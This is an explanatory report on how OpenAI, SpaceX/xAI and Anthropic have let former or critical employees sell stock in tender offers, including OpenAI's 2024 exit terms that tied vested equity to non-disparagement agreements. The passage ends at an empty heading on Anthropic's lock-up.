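# Exclusion of Former and Dissenting Employees from Tender Offers at Private AI Companies

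## What is a tender offer, and why do former employees depend on it?

A tender offer is a time-limited offer to buy shares from many holders at one price. Private companies, whose stock doesn't trade on a public exchange, arrange these offers so that staff and early investors can turn shares into cash. Tender offers are important in artificial intelligence because OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and its rival Anthropic (which makes Claude) became very valuable while still private and paid their staff largely in stock. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that early employees and investors at the two companies sold about $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI bought roughly $7 billion more from current and former employees, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

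The company that arranges a tender offer also decides who may sell in it. It can invite all current and former employees, exclude everyone who has left, or exclude a single person who joined a competitor or criticised the company in public. For a former employee, an invitation may be the only way to get cash for stock she earned years ago. This gives the company leverage over people who know how it builds and tests its systems and who may have dangers to report.

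How strong the hold is depends on the kind of stock she has and on the contracts that come with it.

### Options, stock units and OpenAI's profit units

Stock pay comes in grants that vest in stages. A typical schedule runs for four years, with nothing vesting in the first twelve months and a steady portion vesting each month or quarter after that. Vested equity is the part the employee has already earned, and she usually loses the rest if she resigns.

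A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants the option, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $3 and the share is now worth $40, the holder can buy a $40 share for $3. Anthropic's option holders had $119 billion in paper gains on 30 September 2026, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and about $73 billion of that had vested, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026).

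But exercising an option costs money, and people who leave commonly have only a few months to do it before the option expires. Exercising can also trigger tax. For what US tax law calls non-qualified options, the difference between the exercise price and the share's appraised value counts as income in the year of exercise, even if the holder can't sell any shares. Wilson likewise writes that staff may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the bill.

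A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share, with no exercise price to pay. Private companies often add a second condition to the required period of service: the holder receives no shares until the company lists on an exchange or is acquired. Anthropic, for example, would have booked $2.9 billion of RSU expense had it listed on 30 June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Someone whose RSUs carry this second condition has no shares from them to tender unless the company waives it.

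For years, OpenAI gave employees profit participation units (PPUs) in place of options and RSUs, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* explains. Investors held a right to part of the profits of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary instead of ordinary shares, and PPUs gave employees a similar claim. Employees did not have to exercise PPUs. The wealth adviser Aspiriant, which has OpenAI staff as clients, notes in *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* that PPU sales were typically taxed as capital gains and that newer grants are often RSUs.

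OpenAI converted the PPUs into common stock when it reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own the same type of traditional stock, and current and former employees and investors together held 47% of the company at the time of the change (the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft held the rest). Former employees who hold this stock are now ordinary stockholders, but their shares are not listed on a public exchange.

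### Why the owner of vested stock cannot simply sell it

Vesting gives employees ownership of their equity, but not necessarily the right to sell it. Private companies generally impose a transfer restriction, a contract term that forbids selling shares without the company's consent.

OpenAI (2025) stated in a public notice that July that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any transfer without consent is void. The company counts a pledge as a transfer, so a holder also needs consent to use her stock as security for a loan. The restriction also covers the usual workarounds, including sales through special-purpose vehicles (shell companies that hold the stock and sell interests in themselves), digital tokens that represent shares, and forward contracts, in which a holder takes money now and promises to hand over the shares later. OpenAI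 warns that such deals violate the restriction and may invalidate the underlying equity, so a former employee who tries one risks losing her stock.

The notice is in part a fair warning to would-be buyers about dubious sellers, but it also accurately describes a holder's situation. Anthropic's policy is much the same. Its bylaws void any sale that its board has not approved, according to a notice by Anthropic (2026), and the company does not allow special-purpose vehicles to acquire its stock.

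Transfer restrictions often come with two other terms, a right of first refusal and a repurchase right. Under a right of first refusal, a holder who finds an outside buyer must first offer the shares to the company on the same terms. In principle she gets her money either way, but few investors want to spend weeks on a purchase that the company can take from them at the end. A repurchase right lets the company buy back a holder's shares, sometimes against her will. It usually covers only unvested shares, but harsher versions also cover vested shares after a departure or an alleged breach of contract, at whatever price the contract sets.

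This leaves the holder waiting for an acquisition, a tender offer or a stock-market listing, after which a lock-up usually delays her sales for some months. OpenAI is about eleven years old and has not listed. By Wilson's account, it had completed at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, so tender offers have been the practical way for its former staff to sell their shares.

### From the board's approval to the payment

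The buyers in a tender offer are usually one or more outside investors, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Tender Offers*, though purchases by the company itself are becoming more common. The law firm has worked on more than 250 of these deals in five years. OpenAI relied on investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank before it used its own money in 2026, as Mint reported. Anthropic bought the shares itself in 2025 and brought in outside investors the next year.

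The company runs the tender offer no matter who pays for the shares. In a buyback, its board must authorise the offer and, under the law of Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, confirm that the company has enough surplus to pay for the shares. Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program* also advises the company to check how the offer interacts with transfer restrictions and rights of first refusal, and to obtain any waivers it needs. These waivers allow the shares in the offer to be sold, but everyone else's stock remains restricted.

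The price normally follows the company's latest funding round. Investors in these rounds usually buy preferred stock, which pays out before common stock if the company does badly, so buyers tend to pay 5% to 20% less for the common stock that employees hold, Gunderson Dettmer reports. A company whose shares are in high demand can avoid the discount. Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer paid $25.91 a share, the same price as its February funding round, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

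Eligibility to sell ranges from founders and executives only to all current and former employees, the share-trading firm Forge Global notes in *Private company tender offers*. McKinnon explains in *Ask a MoFo* that the federal rule requiring an offer to go to every holder of the class of shares binds only public companies, so a private company can choose who may sell more or less as it likes.

Companies that include former employees typically let them sell up to 100% of their equity, according to Gunderson Dettmer, because they are glad to get departed holders off the shareholder register. Current employees face a tighter limit, often 20% of vested shares, because the company wants them to keep a stake in its success. Including former employees also has a tax advantage, since the authorities are more likely to treat part of the price as wages if nearly all the sellers are current employees.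 A company that excludes former employees gives up these advantages, so one would expect it to have a reason.

Anthropic has based eligibility on length of service. In 2025 it let current and former staff with at least two years at the company sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It lowered the requirement to twelve months for the 2026 offer, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. IBTimes UK reported that holders sold about 180 million shares in that offer for about $4.66 billion.

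Each person on the list receives an offer document. Carlton Fields advises that it should give the terms, the basis for the price, the tax consequences and the risks of the company's stock, and financial statements normally come with it. McKinnon adds that the company must in practice share any non-public information that would matter to the decision to sell. The company owes this duty to potential participants, so a former employee who is not one of them may not see the accounts or the price, and may first hear of the sale from a newspaper.

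Sellers traditionally have at least 20 business days to decide, but since April 2026 the US securities regulator has allowed ten for certain cash buybacks by the company. A holder who wants to sell states how many shares she is offering and signs a letter of transmittal, the form used to transfer them. The company can also include other promises in the paperwork.

If holders offer more shares than the buyers agreed to take, the company applies a cutback and accepts only part of what each person offered. The cutback need not reduce every order in the same proportion. The method "may or may not be pro rata", according to Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer*. The mechanics do not prevent a company from filling current employees' orders first. After the closing, the buyer must pay promptly, and each seller learns how many shares the buyer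 took.

### One engineer's shares

Suppose a former engineer holds 50,000 vested shares, worth $2 million at the tender price of $40. The sales limit allows each person to sell at most 20% of their holdings. If the company invites her to take part, she can sell 10,000 shares for $400,000 before tax and keep the other 40,000. If it does not, she keeps all 50,000 shares but receives no cash.

If the buyers have set aside $600 million and holders offer shares worth $750 million, a proportional cutback reduces each order to 80% of its original size. A holder who offered 10,000 shares at $40 each would sell 8,000 of them and receive $320,000 instead of $400,000.

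Now suppose she got her shares by exercising non-qualified options at $3 a share when she resigned, which cost her $150,000. If the appraised value was $20 at the time, the tax authorities counted the difference of $17 a share as income. That added $850,000 to her taxable income in a year when she could not sell any of the shares. She may well have borrowed to pay the tax so that she could keep what she had already earned, and an invitation to the tender offer would let her sell shares to repay that debt.

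The 20% limit also prolongs her dependence on the company. The limit applies to the shares she holds at the time of each offer, so three invitations in a row would let her sell 10,000 shares, then 8,000, then 6,400. After three tender offers, which might take three years, she would still hold more than half of her stock and need the company's goodwill to sell the rest.

### Four ways of leaving a person out

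The most direct way to exclude someone from a tender offer is not to invite them. Sometimes this follows from a general rule. Anthropic's service requirement, for example, excludes anyone who left after eight months at the company, regardless of what they later said about it. Sometimes the company singles out a person or a group. The financial effect on the excluded person is the same in both cases, and it can be hard to tell from outside which one happened.

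A company can also invite her but set a lower limit for former employees. If current staff may sell 20% of their shares and former staff 5%, she sells 2,500 shares and receives $100,000 instead of $400,000. The company can then truthfully say that former employees took part. A cutback that fills former employees' orders last has much the same effect and is harder to see, because it appears only in the final allocation.

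The effect of delay is less clear. A former employee who must wait for a later offer keeps her shares, and their price may rise. A month after Anthropic's April tender offer at $25.91 a share, investors in its next funding round paid the equivalent of $58.90, according to Protos, so anyone who had to sit out the offer was better off on paper by May. But the price could as easily have fallen. People in the April offer could choose whether to take that risk, but someone told to wait cannot, and she still has to pay her taxes and rent on time.

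Finally, the company can invite the engineer on the same terms as everyone else but require her to sign something first, such as a release of her legal claims or a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company. She has not formally been excluded, but if she refuses, she is left with $2 million in stock and no cash, just as if she had not been invited. If she signs, she receives $400,000 but gives up her legal claims or her freedom to criticise the company in order to sell shares she already owned. The company can set a condition again at the next offer, since she will still have 40,000 shares to sell.

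## What did OpenAI do to people who left, and what did it change?

Until the spring of 2024, OpenAI attached conditions like these to stock that its staff had already earned. People who resigned received exit papers that tied their vested equity to a general release of legal claims against the company and a lifelong ban on criticising it. Kelsey Piper broke the story at Vox on 17 May 2024. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, she wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

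Piper published the documents themselves on 22 May, and CNBC obtained more of them in June.

### Sixty days to sign, or seven

OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their vested profit participation units, according to Vox. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit agreement expired after only seven days. When one person asked for another week to read the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and got an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a long agreement with millions of dollars at stake. Most of the former employees signed, but a few refused,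 including Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leadership.

One man who declined to sign and went to a lawyer then received a second set of papers. In these, OpenAI warned that if he did not sign, it would exclude him from future tender offers and any other sale it arranged as a private company, but it no longer threatened to cancel his units. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) quotes the same warning from exit papers, along with a requirement that former employees comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI", to take part in a sale. OpenAI could therefore exclude even someone who had signed from a later offer if it decided that she had broken a policy.

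Lawyers reacted differently to the two threats. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But when CNBC asked Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, about OpenAI's control over share sales, he said the company seemed to be playing hardball but was far from alone, since private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over such sales. OpenAI had replaced a threat that shocked people in the industry with one based on a common power. The former employee was somewhat better off under the new threat, because he would keep his units and might sell them after a stock-market listing.

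### The terms that Sam Altman signed

OpenAI drew these powers from the incorporation documents of Aestas, a holding company it had set up to manage employees' equity. One clause cancelled the vested units of any former employee who did not sign a release within 60 days. Another let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. The company had the same discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. It could also redeem a former employee's units at any time for their fair market value in cash.

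The redemption clause worried people partly because employees had to declare to the US tax authorities, each time OpenAI granted them units, that the units' fair market value was $0. Some former employees asked whether the company could therefore take their units for nothing. That seems unlikely, since a unit's value for tax purposes when granted need not match its market value years later. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a repurchase at $0.

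Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, the day after the first Vox article. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation agreement. He added that the exit papers should never have contained the clawback provision, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

But Altman had signed the Aestas documents on 10 April 2023. All three signatures on the signature page that Piper found were his. Kwon told staff that the team had caught the problem only about a month earlier, but he had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline.

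Altman may have signed the documents without reading the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. He was still responsible for the terms, and OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked how they could have got into the documents without his knowledge.

Altman's apology also did not address the newer threat. He promised not to take away vested equity, but in the later exit papers OpenAI threatened only to block its sale. He could have kept his promise and still left a critic with units she could not sell.

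Within days, OpenAI went further and sent former employees a memo stating that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, CNBC reported. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Piper called this a huge step forward but noted that OpenAI had not committed to letting people sell their units if they had refused to sign or had criticised the company.

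One former employee wrote to OpenAI in late May to ask whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances, and whether it would ever force former employees to sell. He had received no answer when CNBC published its report in June. Another person, who had just resigned, wrote on the company's internal chat that leadership's responses had completely broken his trust. He asked Altman how anyone could trust OpenAI to share the benefits of advanced AI if it threatened its own departing staff. The agreements led to a complaint to the US securities regulator that year.

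### Three groups of sellers

OpenAI tried to calm its staff by circulating a summary, obtained by CNBC, of how it ran tender offers. The company had held three by then: in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. It hoped to hold about one a year.

OpenAI had divided the sellers into three groups. Current employees sold first, with a limit of $10 million each in at least two of the offers. Former employees typically sold months later, and their limit in those offers was $2 million. Former employees who now worked for a competitor could not join the tender offers. They sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved, which OpenAI said was necessary to protect sensitive information.

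The tender offer that ended in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The Information reported that OpenAI invited former employees when it expanded that offer, which fits the pattern of letting them in later.

OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed when they left, and that it did not expect this to change. Its statement to Vox in May had covered where people worked but not what they had signed. If the reply to CNBC is accurate, OpenAI never carried out the threat in its exit papers. Neither Vox nor CNBC named anyone OpenAI had barred from a sale.

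Even at the same price, OpenAI treated former employees differently. An employee with $10 million of vested units could sell all of them while she worked at OpenAI, but only a fifth in the equivalent sale after she resigned. She also had to wait her turn, and if the company's value rose in the meantime, the same price was a worse deal for her. OpenAI's statement also used the word "eligible", and under the exit papers, people who did not sign the release were not eligible, so OpenAI could have refused to let them sell without making its statement false.

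### What the company changed in June 2024

OpenAI changed its policy within two weeks of CNBC's report. It shared the new terms through the software it uses to administer equity, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*.

| Term | Earlier practice | Policy from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit | $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff in at least two offers | The same limit for all sellers |
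| Former staff at competitors | Direct sales outside the tender offer | A place in the tender offer, on the same terms as other former staff |
| Forced redemption | OpenAI could redeem a former employee's units at fair market value whenever it chose | OpenAI will not enforce the clause and will revise its documents |
| Order of sale | Former staff typically sold months after current staff | Current staff have priority if holders offer more than the buyers will take |
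| Donation rounds | Probably for current staff only | Not addressed |

The equal limit was a large concession, since it let a former employee with enough stock sell five times as much as before. Former staff at competitors also gained substantially. They had each depended on OpenAI to arrange or approve a direct sale, but in a tender offer they would receive the same documents and deadline as everybody else.

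The new terms protected former employees less against exclusion from tender offers than against forced redemption. OpenAI promised to remove forced redemption from its equity documents, but CNBC's account mentions no such promise about the clause that let the company decide who could take part in a tender offer. A company can usually change a policy more easily than a contract, so if OpenAI kept the clause, it could in principle have returned to the old practice at the next offer. A former employee would then have had trouble proving that OpenAI had broken a binding promise.

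### How priority works in a cutback

The priority for current staff matters only when holders offer more shares than the buyers will take. Former staff may then be unable to sell most of the shares they offered.

Suppose the buyers will take $100 million of stock. Current staff offer $90 million and former staff offer $30 million, for a total of $120 million. In a proportional cutback, everyone sells about 83% of what they offered. If current staff have priority, they sell their full $90 million, and former staff can sell only $10 million of their $30 million.

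| Group | Offered | Sold in a proportional cutback | Sold if current staff have priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | $90 million | $75 million | $90 million |
| Former staff | $30 million | $25 million | $10 million |

Former staff sell a third of what they offered instead of five-sixths, so one who offered $3 million of stock receives $1 million instead of $2.5 million. The buyers spend $100 million either way, so priority moves $15 million of sales from former staff to current staff.

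The result also depends heavily on how much current staff want to sell. If they offer $100 million instead of $90 million, former staff sell nothing, although a proportional cutback would have let them sell 77% of the shares they offered. This weakens the promise of an equal limit, because raising the limit for everyone lets current staff offer more. If buyers don't commit enough extra money to match, former staff may sell less than they would have under the lower limit.

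### The late-2024 sale to SoftBank

OpenAI first applied the new policy that winter, when the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy stock from OpenAI's current and former employees. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) reports that roughly 400 of them could sell at $210 a share and had until 24 December to decide. To qualify, they had to have received their equity more than two years earlier.

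The limit was $10 million for everybody, as OpenAI had promised. Current employees could count on selling the full amount. Former employees might have to sell less if too many people sold, but OpenAI guaranteed that each could sell at least $2 million, provided they held that much. In earlier offers, $2 million had been the most a former employee could sell.

Goldman's source put the eligible stock at $2 billion and SoftBank's maximum purchase at $1.6 billion, so up to $400 million of stock could have been left without a buyer. Because current staff had priority, former staff bore that risk. If former staff had held a quarter of the eligible stock, or $500 million, and everyone had tried to sell everything, a proportional cutback would have let each person sell 80%. With priority, current staff would have sold all $1.5 billion of their stock, and former staff could have sold only $100 million,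 or 20% of theirs. That would have covered the $2 million guarantee for only 50 people.

OpenAI presumably expected many holders to keep some of their stock, since otherwise it might have struggled to honour both promises. Mint puts the sale at $1.5 billion, slightly below SoftBank's maximum, which suggests that OpenAI was roughly right. If that figure is accurate, former staff probably did not have their sales cut back.

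The sale was also the first test of the promise to include people at competitors. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Goldman notes that they seemed to meet the criteria for selling any OpenAI stock they still owned. The old policy would have excluded them. Anthropic declined to say whether any of its employees took part, so it is not publicly known whether the three sold.

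### The sales of October 2025 and August 2026

OpenAI's next offer was about four times as large. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 current and former staff planned to sell about $6 billion of stock to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer. OpenAI then raised the ceiling to $10.3 billion, according to Particle's *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*, and again opened the offer to current and former staff who had held their shares for more than two years.

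More than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock when the offer closed in October. OpenAI had tripled the limit to $30 million a person at the investors' request, according to The Decoder. About 75 people sold the maximum, according to *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Their sales came to about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. None of these accounts mentions a lower limit for former staff.

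Holders offered only about two-thirds of the amount OpenAI had authorised, according to *OpenAI Employees Cash Out $6.6B in Shares at $500B Valuation*. On those figures, OpenAI did not need to reduce anyone's sale, so former staff lost nothing by having lower priority than current staff. The sale is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would treat former staff in an offer with too many sellers.

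In April, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI therefore knew the names of public critics it could have tried to exclude from the October sale, but no report of the offer suggests that it did so. The lack of such reports is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the twelve have not said publicly whether they held eligible stock or tried to sell it, and a quiet exclusion might never reach the press.

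Even less is public about the August 2026 sale, in which OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money. Mint and CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* both report that former employees took part, but neither gives the sales limit or explains how excess orders were handled. When OpenAI is the buyer, its board decides how much stock to buy instead of depending partly on outside investors' demand, so it has much more say over whether former staff face a cutback.

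### Donation rounds

The June 2024 policy did not mention donation rounds, in which OpenAI lets people give vested equity to charity. Donors who give stock directly can avoid capital gains tax, which can increase what the charity receives by up to 40% compared with selling the stock and donating the cash, according to the news aggregator AllMind AI. Because of the transfer restriction, holders need OpenAI's consent to make such a gift. In messages that CNBC saw in 2024, OpenAI had indicated that future rounds would probably be for active employees only.

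OpenAI held equity donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and told staff to expect another after a sale to SoftBank, but it paused the programme during its restructuring, and for a long time nobody could donate. AllMind AI reports that the company wanted to keep tight control of its shareholder register. The pause frustrated current and former employees, some of whom had joined OpenAI partly because it offered a way to donate equity.

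In November 2025 OpenAI let both current and former employees donate equity, according to an internal memo reported by Field (2025) in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. The wait had lasted about 18 months, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). People then had less time to decide than the 20 business days usual in a tender offer, and some had trouble arranging tax advice before the deadline. OpenAI included former staff even though it had expected to exclude them and had never promised them the benefit. The timing also helped donors a little on paper, since the stock's fair market value was about $483 a share by then, compared with about $430 in the October tender offer.

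### The terms in December 2026

OpenAI wrote its June 2024 policy for profit participation units, which it converted into common stock in October 2025. It has not said publicly whether the policy carries over to the new stock, or whether the new documents still let the company choose who may sell. The sales limits, the priority for current staff and the $2 million guarantee may have changed since. Former staff took part in the 2026 buyback, so OpenAI still invited at least some of them.

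The company did change another equity term after the restructuring. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, it stopped making new employees wait six months before any of their stock vested, because it wanted them to take risks without fear of being fired before they had earned any equity. New employees can now leave after a few months and keep some stock. If OpenAI still requires people to own stock for two years before selling it, anyone who leaves that early will be a former employee by the time they can first sell, and current employees will have priority over them if the offer is cut back.

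OpenAI's staff still cannot sell their stock on a public market. The company confirmed on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus but had not decided when to list, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, according to *Die größten Börsengänge 2027*, a German survey of upcoming listings. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

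## How do SpaceX, xAI and Anthropic treat people who have left?

OpenAI's exit papers let it exclude a former employee from a share sale for breaking a company policy. In 2024 TechCrunch reported that SpaceX could likewise ban past and present employees from its tender offers if it deemed them to have violated its written policies or, more vaguely, to have committed "an act of dishonesty against the company," among other reasons.

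SpaceX was a rocket company at the time of the 2024 terms. It became an AI company as well in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, which Musk had founded to build the Grok chatbot. Its business now spans space, connectivity and AI, according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), issued for its stock-market listing that June. Since the merger, SpaceX has also used its stock to pay people who build AI.

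### The dishonesty clause

A company and its critics can easily disagree about what counts as dishonest. If a former engineer says publicly that SpaceX ignored a failed test, this clause lets SpaceX decide whether she is right, mistaken or lying. The policy ground is even easier to meet, because large companies usually have written rules on confidential information and contact with the press. Someone who tells a journalist about a danger has probably broken one of these rules, even if everything she says is true.

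SpaceX generally bought back stock from its staff twice a year, TechCrunch reported, so its employees had more regular chances to sell than OpenAI's did. People SpaceX barred from selling had to wait for a stock-market listing, which had no date in 2024. One former employee said that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time", even though the holder had already paid tax on them. Employees often didn't know about the dishonesty condition when they signed up on the platform that manages their equity.

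Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that it sounded unusual for a tender offer agreement to exclude people for misconduct. Private companies often keep broad discretion over share sales, as OpenAI did, but most apparently don't list misconduct as a reason for using that discretion. Listing it could help employees know what to avoid, but SpaceX's list was open-ended and its main term was vague.

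One unnamed former employee said SpaceX also tried to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, "either with a carrot, or a stick if they have one". SpaceX did not answer TechCrunch's questions. The evidence for its repurchase terms is much stronger.

### Buying back a leaver's shares

TechCrunch saw documents that allowed SpaceX to buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure for any reason, and to pay $0 if it had dismissed the employee for cause. SpaceX has since confirmed both terms, which appear in the standard option agreement attached to its *2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2024). The company adopted this plan in December 2024, after the press had reported the terms, and published it when it applied to list its shares. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised within two weeks of CNBC's report to stop enforcing its own forced redemptions.

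Under the agreement, a departing employee has 60 days to exercise her vested options and loses any that she can't afford to exercise. For six months after she leaves, SpaceX may buy back all or part of the stock she obtained under the plan, at the fair market value set by the board for the day the company gives notice. If SpaceX dismisses her for cause, her unexercised options end immediately, and the company may take the shares she already owns without paying for them.

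The engineer with 50,000 shares paid $150,000 to exercise her options. If the board values the stock at $20 a share when SpaceX gives notice, the company can buy all her shares for $1 million, although a tender offer at $40 would have paid her $2 million. The gap shrinks if the board keeps its valuation close to the tender price. She at least gets cash, which former employees of other private companies may wait years for. But if SpaceX dismisses her for cause after she has exercised, she can lose all the shares without compensation, along with the $150,000 and the tax she paid on $850,000 of income.

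SpaceX defines cause broadly, to include not only serious crimes, fraud and gross misconduct but also an act of dishonesty against the company, unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, and a material violation of any company policy. SpaceX decides "in its sole discretion" whether a departure was for cause. Unless the law protects her, an employee who gives internal test results to a journalist could lose her stock for unauthorised disclosure, even if she did nothing dishonest.

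A dismissed employee might be able to challenge the $0 price. The plan sets the repurchase price for vested shares at their fair market value, with no exception for people dismissed for cause. The $0 figure appears only in the option agreement, under which the plan prevails if the two conflict. The employee could therefore argue that SpaceX owes her fair market value. SpaceX could reply that the plan leaves the terms of a repurchase to the option agreement, and that its board has the power to interpret both documents. An arbitrator would decide, because everyone who joins the plan agrees to binding arbitration of claims arising from it.

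The repurchase right normally lapses six months after a person leaves, but TechCrunch mentioned no time limit on the tender-offer ban. If someone resigned quietly and criticised SpaceX two years later, the company normally couldn't have forced her to sell back her shares, but it might still have excluded her from the next tender offer.

She would also have had almost no other way to sell. SpaceX's board had to approve any outside sale, and the option agreement lists the kinds it did not intend to approve: sales to potential competitors, buyers it considered unfriendly or non-Americans, sales through a broker or online trading site, and sales of only part of a person's holding. A holder therefore had to find a single American buyer for her whole holding without using a broker. SpaceX then had 30 days to buy the stock itself on the same terms. If she sold without approval, the sale was void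 and she could lose the shares. An employee who accepted a new grant also agreed to these limits on all the SpaceX common stock she already held.

SpaceX's older plans still govern stock it granted before December 2024, and their terms may differ in detail. Awards covering about 113 million shares were still outstanding under the 2015 plan in June 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2026).

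### xAI before and after the merger

xAI had its own stock until SpaceX acquired it. The company arranged a tender offer in 2025, but accounts differ on whether people who had left could sell in it. In the merger, current and former staff could convert their xAI shares into SpaceX stock or take cash.

A company has less room to exclude particular shareholders in a merger than in a tender offer, because the buyer wants the whole company and has to deal with every holder's shares, including those of people the management dislikes. Former xAI staff who took SpaceX stock exchanged one private company's shares for another's, but SpaceX listed only about four months later. The repurchase right in SpaceX's 2024 plan, as worded, covers only stock obtained under that plan, so it would not apply to ordinary shares that a former xAI employee received in exchange for her own.

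### Anthropic's two sales

Anthropic let former staff take part in both of its large share sales and used length of service to decide who qualified, but the terms changed considerably from the first sale to the second.

| | 2025 buyback | 2026 tender offer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Anthropic | Outside investors |
| Company valuation | $61.5 billion | $350 billion |
| Minimum service | Two years | One year |
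| Sales limit | 20% of holdings, up to $2 million | None reported |
| Total sold | Several hundred million dollars (planned) | $4.66 billion |

The shorter service requirement made many more people eligible. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK, which cites the company's listing documents. Those who stayed would have had a full year of service when Anthropic prepared the second offer in February 2026. The old two-year rule would have excluded everyone who joined after February 2024.

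If Anthropic applies the service rule without exceptions, it can't use the rule to single out a critic. A researcher with three years' service would qualify whatever she has said about the company since leaving.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic made exceptions to its service rule. According to IBTimes UK, the company's prospectus described the 2026 sellers as selected shareholders, including current and former employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) referred to "some employees" when the plan first became public. The service rule may fully explain both phrases. One year's service is the only condition that Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* mentions for current and former staff. But both phrases would also be accurate if Anthropic had excluded a few people by name.

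Former staff who qualified probably sold as much as they were allowed to offer. The buyers had set aside between $5 billion and $6 billion, and holders sold $4.66 billion, or between 78% and 93% of that. Several investors got less stock than they wanted because employees chose to keep theirs, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). Anthropic therefore didn't need to limit sales or decide which sellers would get priority, a question that matters a great deal at OpenAI.

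IBTimes UK and Financial Express both describe the prospectus, and neither mentions a term tying Anthropic equity to a non-disparagement clause. This is only weak evidence that no such term exists, because OpenAI put such terms in separation agreements, which companies seldom publish. The public learned of OpenAI's terms because former employees leaked the documents.

### What a listing changes

SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $135 a share, which ended its repurchase right and its right of first refusal under the 2024 option agreement. A ban from tender offers also matters much less now, because shareholders can sell to the public through any broker and the company no longer decides who gets a chance to sell. Current employees still immediately lose any options they have not exercised if SpaceX dismisses them for cause.

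Holders could not sell immediately, however. Companies that go public normally impose a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, so that a rush of insider sales does not push down the price. SpaceX's option agreement set a 180-day lock-up for everyone who had exercised options under it, both current and former staff.

SpaceX then relaxed the schedule. Quartz (2026) reported that insiders could sell up to 20% of their eligible shares once the company had published its results for April to June. According to BNN Bloomberg (2026), more shares could be released over the following months if the company and its stock did well, and any remaining shares would be released at the end of the six months. The six months end in the second week of December 2026. Musk's shares stay locked for 366 days, Asianet Newsable (2026) notes, so a former engineer can sell her shares about half a year before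 he can.

SpaceX kept some power to choose whom to favour. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reserved 5% of the shares in the offering for certain employees and other people, potentially including business contacts and executives' friends and families. The people it chose could buy about $3.75 billion of stock at the offer price and sell it without a lock-up. A former employee left off this list kept the right to sell her own shares, but she had to hold them while others sold freely.

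### Anthropic's lock-up

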